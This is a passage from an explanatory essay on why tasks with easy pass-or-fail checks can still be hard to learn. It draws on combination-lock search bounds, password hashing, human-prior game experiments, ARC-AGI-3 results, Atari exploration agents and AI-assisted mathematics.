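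A curriculum, meaning a sequence of easier tasks that leads up to a hard one, can serve the same purpose as checkpoints. For example, a learner could face 20 locks, with lengths from one step to 20, that have the same good action at every position they share. It opens the one-step lock after at most one failure. In the two-step lock, it already knows the first action and only has to find the second. By continuing this way, it opens all 20 locks in at most 40 attempts. Random search on the final lock alone takes about 2²⁰ attempts, while even a loose bound on random search along such a curriculum grows only as about the cube of the number of steps, which is 8,000 for 20 steps.

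Practicing on shorter locks works even if the position is hidden, because each one has its own check. The locks must share their good actions, since practice on 19 unrelated locks would teach the learner nothing about the twentieth. Someone also has to build the shorter locks, which may be hard for a problem nobody has solved.

### Starting in the middle

Developers who train an AI in a simulator can often choose where an attempt begins. The simplest option is to end an attempt early and return to the start. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) examines restarts at random moments in small grid worlds. A restart helps an attempt that has wandered away from the goal and hurts one that was getting close, so the effect depends on the task and on how often restarts happen. In a combination lock, restarting after a wrong action saves the remaining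 steps of an attempt that can no longer succeed, but it doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed.

Starting near the end seems to help much more. Suppose the learner can start a hidden lock just before the last step, with an even chance of being on the good track. It finds the last action within a few tries. It then starts one step earlier, finds the right action there, and works backwards through the whole lock in perhaps a hundred attempts.

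Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked when this kind of access is enough in general. Their learner has a list of candidate policies and must find one that does nearly as well as the best of them. They prove three results. The negative results apply to deterministic algorithms that must return a policy from the list.

Letting the learner return to any situation it has already seen isn't enough. Even a learner that can start from any situation it chooses fails on this construction, because situations on the bad track outnumber those on the good track by a factor of about 2^*H*, where *H* is the number of steps. With 20 steps, the ratio is about a million to one, so nearly every situation the learner picks for testing is useless.

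Another option is to give the learner a ready-made mixture of starting points that covers the important situations well. This can also fail, because the mixture may contain decoys. In the paper's example, a quarter of the starting points lie on the good track, half on the bad track and a quarter on a decoy track that the learner could never reach from the real start. The right sequence always earns a reward if it starts on the good track, earns one at random half the time on the bad track, and never earns one on the decoy track. Its overall success rate is ¼ × 1 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × 0 = ½. Every wrong sequence also succeeds half the time, so the rewards contain no information about which sequence is right.

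Combining the two kinds of access works, at least for problems in which a small number of underlying positions produce many different appearances, and when the mixture covers every possible next step well. The learner draws a starting point from the mixture and returns to that same point any number of times. By trying each final action there several times, it can find out what kind of situation it is in and then work backwards from the end.

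Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, describes two difficulties behind these results. A learner has to gather information about parts of the task it hasn't reached, and when it judges a choice, it has to allow for mistakes it may make later. Starting from a good mixture of points helps with exploration, and returning repeatedly to the same point limits the later errors.

The 2025 paper left open whether a good mixture is enough by itself when the list is certain to contain the best policy. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, August 2026) showed that it is not, and stated that the results came from GPT 5.6 Pro. Li's proof adds another hidden lock to the second half of the task, so that working backwards helps only a learner that already knows the ending. With a stricter requirement on the mixture, the exponent falls from the order of *H* to the order of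 √*H*. For a task of 100 steps, the exponent would fall from around 100 to around 10, although the constants in Li's bounds are large enough to matter. The older guarantees of polynomial sample complexity need a much stronger assumption, that for every policy on the list, the list also contains the best improvement of that policy at any single step.

In practice, restarts are most useful when someone already knows what the middle of a successful attempt looks like. The pass/fail check can't provide that knowledge, and without it the learner would have to search among useless starting points.

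### Passwords and one-way functions

A random password is a hidden lock that people build on purpose. There are about 3 × 10³⁹ possible 20-character passwords drawn from the 94 printable characters on a standard keyboard. At a trillion guesses a second, finding the right one would take about 46 billion billion years on average. If the login page showed how many characters at the beginning were correct, an attacker could find it after at most 1,860 wrong guesses. This is why a well-designed login page rejects a near miss in the same way as any other wrong guess, and why careful programmers make the comparison take the same time however close the guess is.

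The lock bounds assume that the learner can only submit attempts and read the verdicts. An AI system can often read the check itself, which might let it skip the search. For example, if a program compares the login with a password written in its source code, the system can solve the task by reading the code.

Cryptographers prevent this with one-way functions. A one-way function is quick to compute, but given its output for a random input, any feasible computation has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. A website can store the function's output for each password instead of the password itself. When someone logs in, the site applies the function to what they typed and compares the result with the stored output. An attacker who steals the stored outputs and knows the function can check guesses just as easily, but still has to search for an input that matches.

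One-way functions are the limiting case for the verifiability thesis because the function and its output together determine which inputs would pass, so the learner lacks only the computing power to find one. A similar barrier exists in learning from data. Liu and colleagues mention that fitting certain simple models with hidden states is at least as hard as "learning parity with noise". In that problem, the learner must recover a secret string of bits after being told whether the sums of many selections of its bits are odd or even, with some of the answers wrong. Theorists conjecture that this is computationally hard however much data the learner has.

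The bounds for locks are proven, but the existence of one-way functions is still a conjecture. Proving it would also prove that P and NP are different. People trust a particular function because many have tried and failed to break it, but sometimes someone does find a shortcut. The bound for the hidden lock holds for every algorithm that has only the verdicts to go on, so no such algorithm can find a shortcut.

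### Worst cases and typical tasks

The hidden lock refutes the claim that any task with an easy pass-or-fail check is easy to learn. Like the password, the lock has every property on Wei's list except a continuous reward. It therefore refutes the popular version of the thesis, which usually leaves out that property, but not the version with Wei's full list.

The visible lock shows that the objection can be overstated. Its check also gives no reward before the first success, but a learner that keeps track of its failures succeeds after only about ten of them. A long run of zero reward therefore prevents success only if the learner gets no other information from its attempts, or ignores that information, as standard policy-gradient training largely does.

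A bound like this also describes only the worst case. It shows that some tasks with easy checks are exponentially hard to start, but not how common those tasks are. Most tasks people care about are probably not pure locks. A programmer can run half-finished code and see what it does, and a mathematician can often prove a lemma before the theorem that depends on it. Parts of a task may still behave like a lock, for instance when a proof needs an unusual construction whose value becomes clear only once the proof is complete.

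The bounds also assume a learner with no idea which action is good, and a better prior can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose the learner's prior gives the right choice a probability *q* at each step, independently of the other steps. Its success rate over *H* steps is then *q*^*H*. With 20 steps and *q* = 0.5, the first success takes about a million attempts on average. With *q* = 0.8 it takes about 87, and with *q* = 0.9 about eight, even if the position is hidden and there is no partial credit. The number of attempts still grows exponentially with the number of steps, so at *q* = 0.9 a task of 200 steps takes about 1.4 billion.

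The theory explains little about where such a prior comes from. Foster and Rakhlin note that the existing guarantees for policy-gradient methods require the learner's data to already cover the relevant situations. Researchers also study this condition in language models, where they call it coverage. Foster and Rakhlin consider it unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice, and what part it will play as more AI systems start from powerful pretrained models.

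## How much does prior knowledge shorten the search for human players?

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), people took under two minutes on average to finish an unfamiliar video game when they could recognise the objects in it, and about twenty minutes when they couldn't. The versions looked different but had the same reward, underlying structure and shortest route to success, so the experiment comes close to directly testing whether reaching a first success depends on more than being able to check for it.

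### A key, a door and one reward

The player uses the arrow keys to move a small figure across platforms and up ladders. The player gets a reward only after the figure picks up a key and then reaches a door. Touching an enemy, landing on spikes or falling off the lowest platform resets the game. The researchers modelled it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that had been very hard for learning agents.

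A different group of 120 people played each version, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Players were told to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but not what the goal was. They earned $1 for finishing and had at most 30 minutes. The game ends at the first success, so the time to finish is also the length of the search.

| Version | Mean minutes | Mean deaths | Distinct game states visited |
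|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain blocks instead of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects with reversed meanings | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| As in the 4.7-minute version, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
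| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All object cues masked | about 20 | about 40 | about 27,000 |

Replacing the objects with plain coloured blocks more than doubled the time players took, partly because they no longer knew what to do first. In the original game, nearly all players fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did. The game gives no credit for picking up the key, so players of the original were setting that intermediate goal themselves, and most players didn't do so when they couldn't recognise the key.

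Misleading pictures slowed players more than uninformative ones. In the reversed version, the enemy and the spikes looked like coins and ice cream, the ladders looked like fire, and the key and the door looked like spikes and enemies. Players took 6.1 minutes, significantly longer than with plain blocks.

The most useful assumptions were very general. A plain block still stands out from the background, so it is an obvious place to explore. When the researchers put a coloured block on every spot on the platforms, most of them decoys, the average time rose from 4.3 minutes to 7.7. Filling the empty space with textures like those of the platforms and ladders hid what a player could stand on or climb, cues that psychologists call *affordances*, and the game took 4.7 minutes. Players who discovered that one texture was solid could still look for it elsewhere. When every platform and ladder looked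 different, they could no longer do this, and the time rose to 7.6 minutes.

When all of these cues were masked at once, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The learner with a memory opens a visible combination lock the same way. Players could no longer guess well, but they could still see where the figure was and remember where it had died, which is probably why they needed about 40 deaths and not thousands.

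The players also still knew how gravity and arrow keys normally work. In an otherwise normal game, making gravity pull sideways raised the time to about three minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys. The researchers then combined the masked objects with reversed gravity and scrambled keys in one version. They found it extremely hard to finish, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

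### How firm is the twenty-minute figure?

The 20-minute average for the hardest version is the least reliable number in the experiment. Many people quit, and the researchers raised the pay to $2.25 to keep them playing. The paper doesn't report what share quit or how they were counted in the average. If the slowest players were the most likely to quit, the average is too low. The higher pay also gave these players a different incentive from everyone else.

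The 30-minute limit matters too. Hiding the objects among decoys multiplied the original time by about 4.3, and removing the cues to platforms and ladders multiplied it by about 4.2. The fully masked game would take over 32 minutes if these two effects multiplied, as independent factors in a success rate would, and 13.5 minutes if the extra minutes added up. The reported figure is between the two, but the average could not have reached 32 minutes because the experiment stopped everyone at 30.

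None of these problems affects the other versions much. Their differences from the original are large and statistically significant, and each version had its own group of 120 people.

### Did the masked games just look more confusing?

Masking a cue can also make a picture more cluttered, which might slow players down regardless of what they know. To check this, Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning agent on masked games. The agent had no prior knowledge of ladders or keys, so failing to recognize them could not slow it down. If it also slowed down on the masked games, clutter would be the more likely cause.

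The full game was too hard for the researchers' agents, so they used a smaller one in which a robot has to reach a princess. A standard agent did not come close to finishing even this in 10 million steps. An agent with *curiosity*, an extra reward for reaching situations it could not yet predict, succeeded after about 4 million actions. The extra reward gave it something to learn from before the first real reward. Masking the meanings, the objects or the affordances made no significant difference.

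Masking visual similarity nearly doubled the number of actions the agent needed. The researchers attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors to every part of an image and so tends to process similar-looking things in the same way. If they are right, the agent's design gave it a prior even without any experience.

This control supports the main result less firmly than it might seem to. For each version, the researchers averaged five successful runs and left out any that failed. If masking made the agent fail more often, the averages would not show it, even though the failure rate matters most for a first success. Five runs are also too few to detect a modest slowdown. The human times in the table come from a different, larger game.

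The researchers tested people on two versions of the small game. Forty people finished the normal version in just under a minute, with about 3,000 actions. Another forty took about two minutes and 6,500 actions when new textures hid what the objects were. The agent therefore needed roughly 1,300 times as many actions as the first group and 600 times as many as the second. Familiar pictures account for a factor of about two, so most of the gap remains. Some of the rest must come from other knowledge, such as how objects fall, and some from people's better memory and planning, but the experiment can't separate them.

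### When knowledge hides the better answer

Prior knowledge can also make a success harder to reach. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues placed a robot and a princess on the screen and hid extra rewards in what looked like empty space. All 30 participants assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

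The players' assumption gave them a quick success but also stopped them from looking elsewhere. A prior moves probability towards attempts that have worked in similar situations. This raises the success rate *p* for most games, because their designers share the players' assumptions, and lowers it for a game built to defy them.

### Giving players the rules

In *Human learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues tested the effect of adding prior knowledge by having some people read the original manual of the game *Frostbite* before playing it. According to *Playing Atari Ball Games with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019), this raised the average score in the first episode from 356 to 1,848. Because *Frostbite* awards points throughout, the result shows how well people played early on, not how long they took to get a first reward.

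In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) did much the same with a language model. They wrote 70 short text games that hide both their rules and their goals. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of the games. When the researchers added a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, with no advice on strategy, it beat 69. Many of the games include a sandbox for experiments, which the model almost stopped using when given the rules.

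The model and the test for winning were the same in both conditions, so this is strong evidence that the missing knowledge held the model back. It also shows how much stating the goal can help. Training tasks for language models typically state the goal in the prompt, so most mathematics and coding problems lack part of the difficulty of these games.

For each of the 70 games, at least one person won on a first attempt. But the players were mostly keen puzzle solvers, and the researchers recorded their play only to confirm that the games could be won, so we can't infer from this how an average person would do.

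Ordinary participants have more mixed results. In *Language and Experience* (2025), the median player solved nine of ten new games within ten lives. In one game that required trying out combinations of objects, a quarter of the players tested the combinations systematically and did about as well as a computer model built for such games, while 40% solved at most one of the four levels. Players couldn't tell from prior knowledge which combination would work, so success depended more on how they searched.

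*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) also finds that students and AI agents search differently. After a disappointing round, the students set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. The students also varied their actions more from one round to the next. However, the comparison uses only the top three of the 21 to 30 students who played each game, so it probably overstates how well people in general do.

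### Masking cues for models

The 2018 agent had to learn everything from its own play. A pretrained language model has been trained on text about keys and doors, so masking should hurt its performance in roughly the way it hurts people's.

One sign of this is how quickly such models reach a first win. *Reason to Play* (2026) counted the steps that people and AI systems took to win each level of several games for the first time. The distribution of step counts for reasoning language models was 5 to 11 times closer to the human distribution than that for deep reinforcement learning agents. But these systems differ in many ways besides what they know, so masking is a better test.

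*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2026) applied the method of Dubey and colleagues to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. A separate agent learned to play in a grid world with a key and a door. The model rated clips of the agent's past play by how meaningful they looked, and the agent then practised more on the highly rated ones. In one example episode, the model picked out moments such as collecting the key long before the agent had learned to value them.

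The researchers then changed only the pictures that the adviser saw, not the task or the agent's own view. Swapping the pictures, so that a trap might look like the goal, slowed the agent's learning significantly. Replacing the objects with random noise reduced its performance to that of a standard method without an adviser. This design avoids the problem of clutter, at least for the agent. But the adviser doesn't choose any actions and only influences which past experience the agent learns from, so its effect on the first success is indirect.

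Names can carry the same kind of information as pictures. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model to propose how an environment works, then tests the proposals against data. The method performed worse when the names of objects and places were replaced with less informative labels.

Masking seems to matter less when the model doesn't have to discover the rules. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) gave models the formal rules of 35 games and asked them to work out the position several moves later. Disguising the terms in the rules reduced performance only mildly. Dictionary words with unrelated meanings reduced it more than random strings did, much as reversed pictures slowed people more than plain blocks.

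### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 games that tests how well people and AI systems explore something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose co-founder François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI series, released it in March 2026. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and on each turn the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, which form a small curriculum. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

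The designers made lucky successes rare. Their technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), allows a random player to beat a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, with some leniency for tutorials. Levels after the tutorial also had to remain unbeaten through a million random steps.

The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". They rely on what psychologists call *core knowledge*: that things hold together as objects, that some shapes are symmetrical, that objects fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The games therefore leave out roughly what the plain blocks removed in the 2018 experiment, but keep the assumptions about objects that mattered more there.

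*ARC-AGI-3* states that current reasoning models can automate a domain if they know enough about it and it offers exact feedback, which is close to the verifiability thesis with the missing condition added. By contrast, it describes human reasoning as not bound by domain knowledge. The 2018 results suggest that people can manage without specific knowledge of keys and ladders, though they take a few more minutes, but that they struggle badly without more basic knowledge.

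The Foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, in the sense that some people finished each game, not that everyone did. About ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the designers kept only those that at least two people finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. Players reached the end in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten players finished the easiest game, and two of fourteen finished the hardest.

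A system's score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level it completes, the scoring divides the number of actions a typical person needed by the number the system used, and squares the result. A system that needs ten times as many actions as a person would get 1% for the level, but official runs stop at about five times the human number, and completing a level at that limit would earn 4%.

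| Date in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at release | 0.5% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning retained between turns | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra, with its reasoning retained between turns | 100% |
| December | Tufa Labs, winner of the open competition | 72.56% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September scores and reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score on 18 November. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the competition result, which comes from a system anyone can run offline.

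The two September scores belong to the same model. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long histories so that they still fit. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that these two settings tripled an earlier model's score. Retaining the reasoning helps the model learn from its earlier moves, just as memory helps a player open the visible lock, but it doesn't change what the model knows when it starts a game.

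Constantin (2026) drew a stronger conclusion in the headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The headline is fair for the last 37 points. But the model scored 62.7% without this help, and the best score six months earlier was 0.5%, so most of the improvement probably came from the model. The scores can't show whether it had become better at exploring in general or had practised on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers' models had seen a great many tasks like those in the two earlier ARC benchmarks.

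ARC-AGI-3 also provides little evidence about the order in which models master tasks during training, because it measures how a finished system explores a new game while playing it. A model could explore new games poorly and still learn one of them well after millions of training attempts.

The form of a game also mattered when Battleday and colleagues translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into text. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people, though its official score on the benchmark at release was 0.4%. Five games are a small sample, and a written description may already reveal which parts of the picture are objects. The Foundation doubts that seeing the grid is the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game in its original format when it used a harness that researchers had built by hand. That harness included strategies the researchers had worked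 out themselves, and the score on another game stayed at zero even with it.

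## When the check stays the same, what decides when a task is mastered?

Some groups of tasks share a single kind of check. One emulator provides the score in every Atari game, one proof checker can verify a proof in any branch of mathematics, and one multiplication confirms any factorisation of a number into two primes. AI has mastered many tasks years later than others that share the same check, so ease of checking alone does not decide how soon it masters a task.

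### Breakout, Pong and a game nobody could start

In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent trained to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. In Breakout it averaged 401 points, compared with 32 for a professional human tester. In Pong it beat the game's built-in opponent by about 19 points, while the tester beat the same opponent by 9. DQN scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the tester averaged 4,367.

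The scores from pressing keys at random largely explain this. In Breakout, the ball sometimes hits the paddle by accident and breaks a brick, so random play scores 1.7 points a game. In Pong, it wins about one rally in 70. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first points come from picking up a key. To reach it, the player has to climb down a ladder, cross a gap by rope, climb down again, jump over a rolling skull and climb another ladder, and loses a life if a jump is badly timed. Random play scores nothing in this game, and DQN explored by ε-greedy, the method that takes exponentially long to open a combination lock.

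The scoring in *Montezuma's Revenge* never changed while the best agents went from zero to hundreds of thousands of points, so a difference in checks can't explain their progress. A defender of the verifiability thesis can fairly object to comparing the game with Pong, because the two checks aren't equally good. *Montezuma's Revenge* does badly on continuous reward, the fifth of Wei's properties, because its score stays at zero for long stretches, while Pong's changes after every rally.

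### How agents got past the first room

The first real progress came from paying agents to see new things. Theorists had long used bonuses based on how often a learner has visited a situation, but almost every Atari screen differs a little from every other, so a plain count would nearly always be zero or one. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces it with a *pseudo-count*. A model estimates the probability ρ of a screen, learns from that screen once, and then estimates its probability again as ρ′. If these were ordinary frequencies, with *N* visits in *n* observations, they would equal *N*/*n* and (*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1). Solving for *N* gives

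*N* = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A screen whose probability rises from 0.010 to 0.011 therefore counts as seen about ten times, even if the agent has never seen that exact image. The agent gets a bonus that shrinks as *N* grows. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) credits the idea with substantial progress on the game and tests better models for estimating the probabilities.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) measures novelty more simply. One neural network, with random, fixed weights, turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers by training on the screens the agent has seen. It predicts badly on unfamiliar screens, so its error can serve as the bonus. Both bonuses serve the same purpose as optimism in the visible lock.

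Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, trained an agent using a recording of one successful game. The agent started each attempt from a state in the recording, first near the end and then progressively earlier, and learned from the game's own rewards without copying the demonstrator's moves. In a toy problem, they showed that standard methods need time exponential in the number of states between rewards, while theirs needs quadratic time. This is roughly because the agent learns *N* steps one at a time, and practising each one means playing through at most *N* steps.

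*Go-Explore* (2019) needs no demonstration. It keeps an archive of states it has reached, returns to a promising one without exploring on the way, and explores from there. Once it has found a high-scoring route in a predictable version of the game, it trains a policy by imitation to follow that route reliably. *Agent57* (2020) went back to novelty bonuses and added a controller that adjusts how much the agent explores and how far ahead it looks. It was the first agent to beat the standard human scores on all 57 games of the usual Atari benchmark.

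| Agent | What helped it reach rewards | Approximate score on *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2015 | Random key presses only | 0 |
| Pseudo-counts, 2017 | Bonus for unfamiliar screens | 3,700 |
| Random network distillation, 2018 | Bonus for screens it predicts badly | 8,200 |
| Salimans and Chen, 2018 | Starting points from one demonstration | 74,500 |
| *Go-Explore*, 2019 | Return to saved states | 43,000 |
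| *Go-Explore* with domain knowledge, 2019 | Saved states and facts about the game | 650,000 |
| *Agent57*, 2020 | Novelty bonuses with automatic adjustment | 9,400 |

The results in this table aren't directly comparable because the agents worked under different conditions. A demonstration shows an agent a route that the others had to find, and returning to saved states requires a simulator that can save them, which a robot in a kitchen doesn't have. *Agent57* scored far lower than *Go-Explore*, but it was a general agent that also had to handle 56 other games.

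The two *Go-Explore* scores make the cleanest comparison because only the domain knowledge differed. Adding it raised the score about fifteenfold. In *Pitfall*, another Atari game with rare rewards, the version with domain knowledge was the first algorithm to score above zero. These results agree with the masking experiments on human players.

### Skiing

Some Atari games that AI mastered late were not hard to start. In *Skiing*, the player steers downhill through gates, each marked by a pair of flags, and the score is the time taken, as a negative number in hundredths of a second. The game adds five seconds for each missed gate, but only at the end of the run. Every run earns a score, and scores vary between runs, so there is no zero-reward barrier.

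It was still very hard for agents. *Agent57* scored −4,203, slightly better than the human figure of about −4,337, but three other agents in the same results scored between −14,576 and −24,271. Two of those did worse than random play, which scores about −17,100. The obstacle seems to be *credit assignment*, working out which of many earlier actions caused a result. An agent that finishes with a large penalty has to learn that the penalty came from steering slightly wrong at a gate hundreds of moves earlier. The repaired thesis doesn't cover tasks like this, which are verifiable and easy to start but still slow to learn.

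The amount of practice also mattered a lot. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists the scores of *Agent57* after 1 billion frames and after 90 billion, which is about 48 years of continuous play at normal speed. Its score rose from 3,094 to 252,890 in *Alien*, but only from 97.9 to 99.9 in *Boxing*, where the maximum is 100. Changing the agent also improved scores. MEME, a newer agent, reached 861,781 in *Asterix* after 200 million frames, more than *Agent57* reached with 450 times as many.

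### A counterexample anyone can check

Computers have been able to check formal proofs since the late 1960s, decades before AI could find any that mathematicians cared about. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is an extreme example of the gap between checking and finding. It concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only polynomials. A map's *Jacobian determinant* measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if that number is the same everywhere and not zero, another polynomial map can undo the first one.

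In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had found, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. Aragon, in *One Tiny Map*, writes it out in full. It turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into three new numbers:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

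The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), so it has no inverse. A reader can confirm by hand in a few minutes that both points go to the same place.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, July 2026), Terence Tao writes that the example is extremely quick to verify, but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. A rough count supports the second claim. Three polynomials of these degrees can have 239 coefficients in total. If each could be any whole number from −3 to 12, the range that occurs here, there would be about 10²⁸⁸ maps to try.

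The check was also ready in advance. Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical statements in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, already contained the Jacobian conjecture. Volunteers could therefore test the counterexample against a statement that nobody had written to suit it. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently confirmed the counterexample in a different proof checker. Their entry is dated 20 July, the day after the model had been at work.

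The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed a similar course. For several years, Lean's main library, Mathlib, had contained the definitions needed to state it before an OpenAI model proved part of it in October 2026. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function lie on the centre line of a strip. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that the model excluded them from the outer quarter of the strip, and that the formal statement takes nine lines, which leaves little room for trickery. Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis the next month in 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

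In both cases the check existed first, and success came when the searcher improved. But models, budgets and the number of people trying all grew over the same years, and we can't tell from two famous successes which of these mattered most.

### What share of a fixed list has AI solved?

A list of problems fixed in advance is better evidence because it includes the failures. In *OEIS Open* (2026), Tom Adamczewski of the research institute Epoch AI ran several models on 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A conjecture counts as resolved only if Lean accepts a proof of it or of its negation. *Formal Conjectures* has a frozen set of 100 open problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 harder problems from the hundreds that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. OpenAI released a large batch of results in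 October 2026, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that about 4,000 problems were attempted.

| List | Problems | Share solved | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEIS Open | 492 | 30% by the best model, at up to $50 a problem | August 2026 |
| Random subset of OEIS Open | 100 | 44% by the best model, at up to $200 a problem | August 2026 |
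| *Formal Conjectures*, frozen open set | 100 | 17%, by people or AI | Autumn 2026 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 3% by the best model, at up to $300 a problem | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 25%, by people or AI | 29 October 2026 |
| OpenAI's attempted problems | About 4,000 | 9%, some only in part | October 2026 |

In Epoch AI's own runs on the integer-sequence and Erdős lists, a proof counted only if Lean accepted it, yet the share of problems solved ranged from 3% to 44%. Most of that difference comes from the problems. Adamczewski thinks few people had ever worked on most of the integer-sequence conjectures, and for 47% of them the encyclopedia's entry for the sequence lists no links or references. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, picked the 68 Erdős problems because they seemed difficult and interesting, and mathematicians had failed to solve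 most of them for decades.

The choice of model also affects how many of the same conjectures are solved. With identical software and a $50 limit, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30% of the integer-sequence problems and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 22%. AlphaProof Nexus, a more elaborate Google DeepMind system built on a model a few months older, had solved 9% at a similar cost per solution. Spending more also helps, but each tenfold increase added only about ten percentage points for the newer models. At that rate, getting from 9% to 30% would take more than a hundred times the money.

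Feedback beyond pass or fail can matter more than extra search. *Formal Conjectures* also tests systems on 100 statements that are not open problems. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 26.5% when it had to write a proof in one go, and on 62% when it could run Lean, read the errors and try again. Giving the older AlphaProof system 16 times as many search steps raised its success rate only from 43.1% to 48.7%. Luna also used more computing when it could retry, so the comparison is only suggestive.

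Repeated attempts on the Erdős problems come close to measuring the success rate *p* for individual problems. Adamczewski and Bloom retried problems from their list with GPT-6 Astra, often with bigger budgets. The model solved one graph-colouring problem in six out of six attempts and a problem about prime factors in four out of four. It solved Erdős's oldest problem, from 1931, in two of four attempts, and two others in one of three attempts each. It failed in all 172 attempts on 56 other problems.

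The model's success rate can't be the same on every problem. Across the 61 problems with repeated attempts, it succeeded 14 times in 192. At that average rate, the chance of six successes in six attempts at a given problem would be about one in seven million. For the 56 unsolved problems, the average success rate is probably below 2%, though it may be zero for some and higher for others. All 61 problems had the same check, so the check can't explain these differences.

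The total then rose to 17 of 68 within two months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, attributes many of the new solutions to OpenAI's October release. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result in that release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this at $100 to $1,000, in the same range as Epoch's budget. If that is right, most of the improvement came from a better model rather than a bigger search. However, the average covers only the results OpenAI published and excludes the cost of the roughly 3,600 failures.

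The full list of Erdős problems is a worse measure because it keeps growing. According to *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026), the share marked as resolved rose from 35.5% in September 2025 to 47.2% by 17 October 2026. The number unresolved still rose slightly, from 640 to 645, because the website added 229 problems. About 13 existing problems a month changed to resolved over this period. Quanta Magazine reports 111 such changes in the previous 20 months, or between five and six a month.

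Much of the increase came from finding published solutions rather than from new mathematics. Scientific American reports that AI helped move about 100 problems to "solved" in the months after October 2025, mostly in this way. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) raises the same problem with a project that screened 700 supposedly open Erdős problems and settled 13. We can't treat 13 in 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include old results and nobody had established that all 700 were open.

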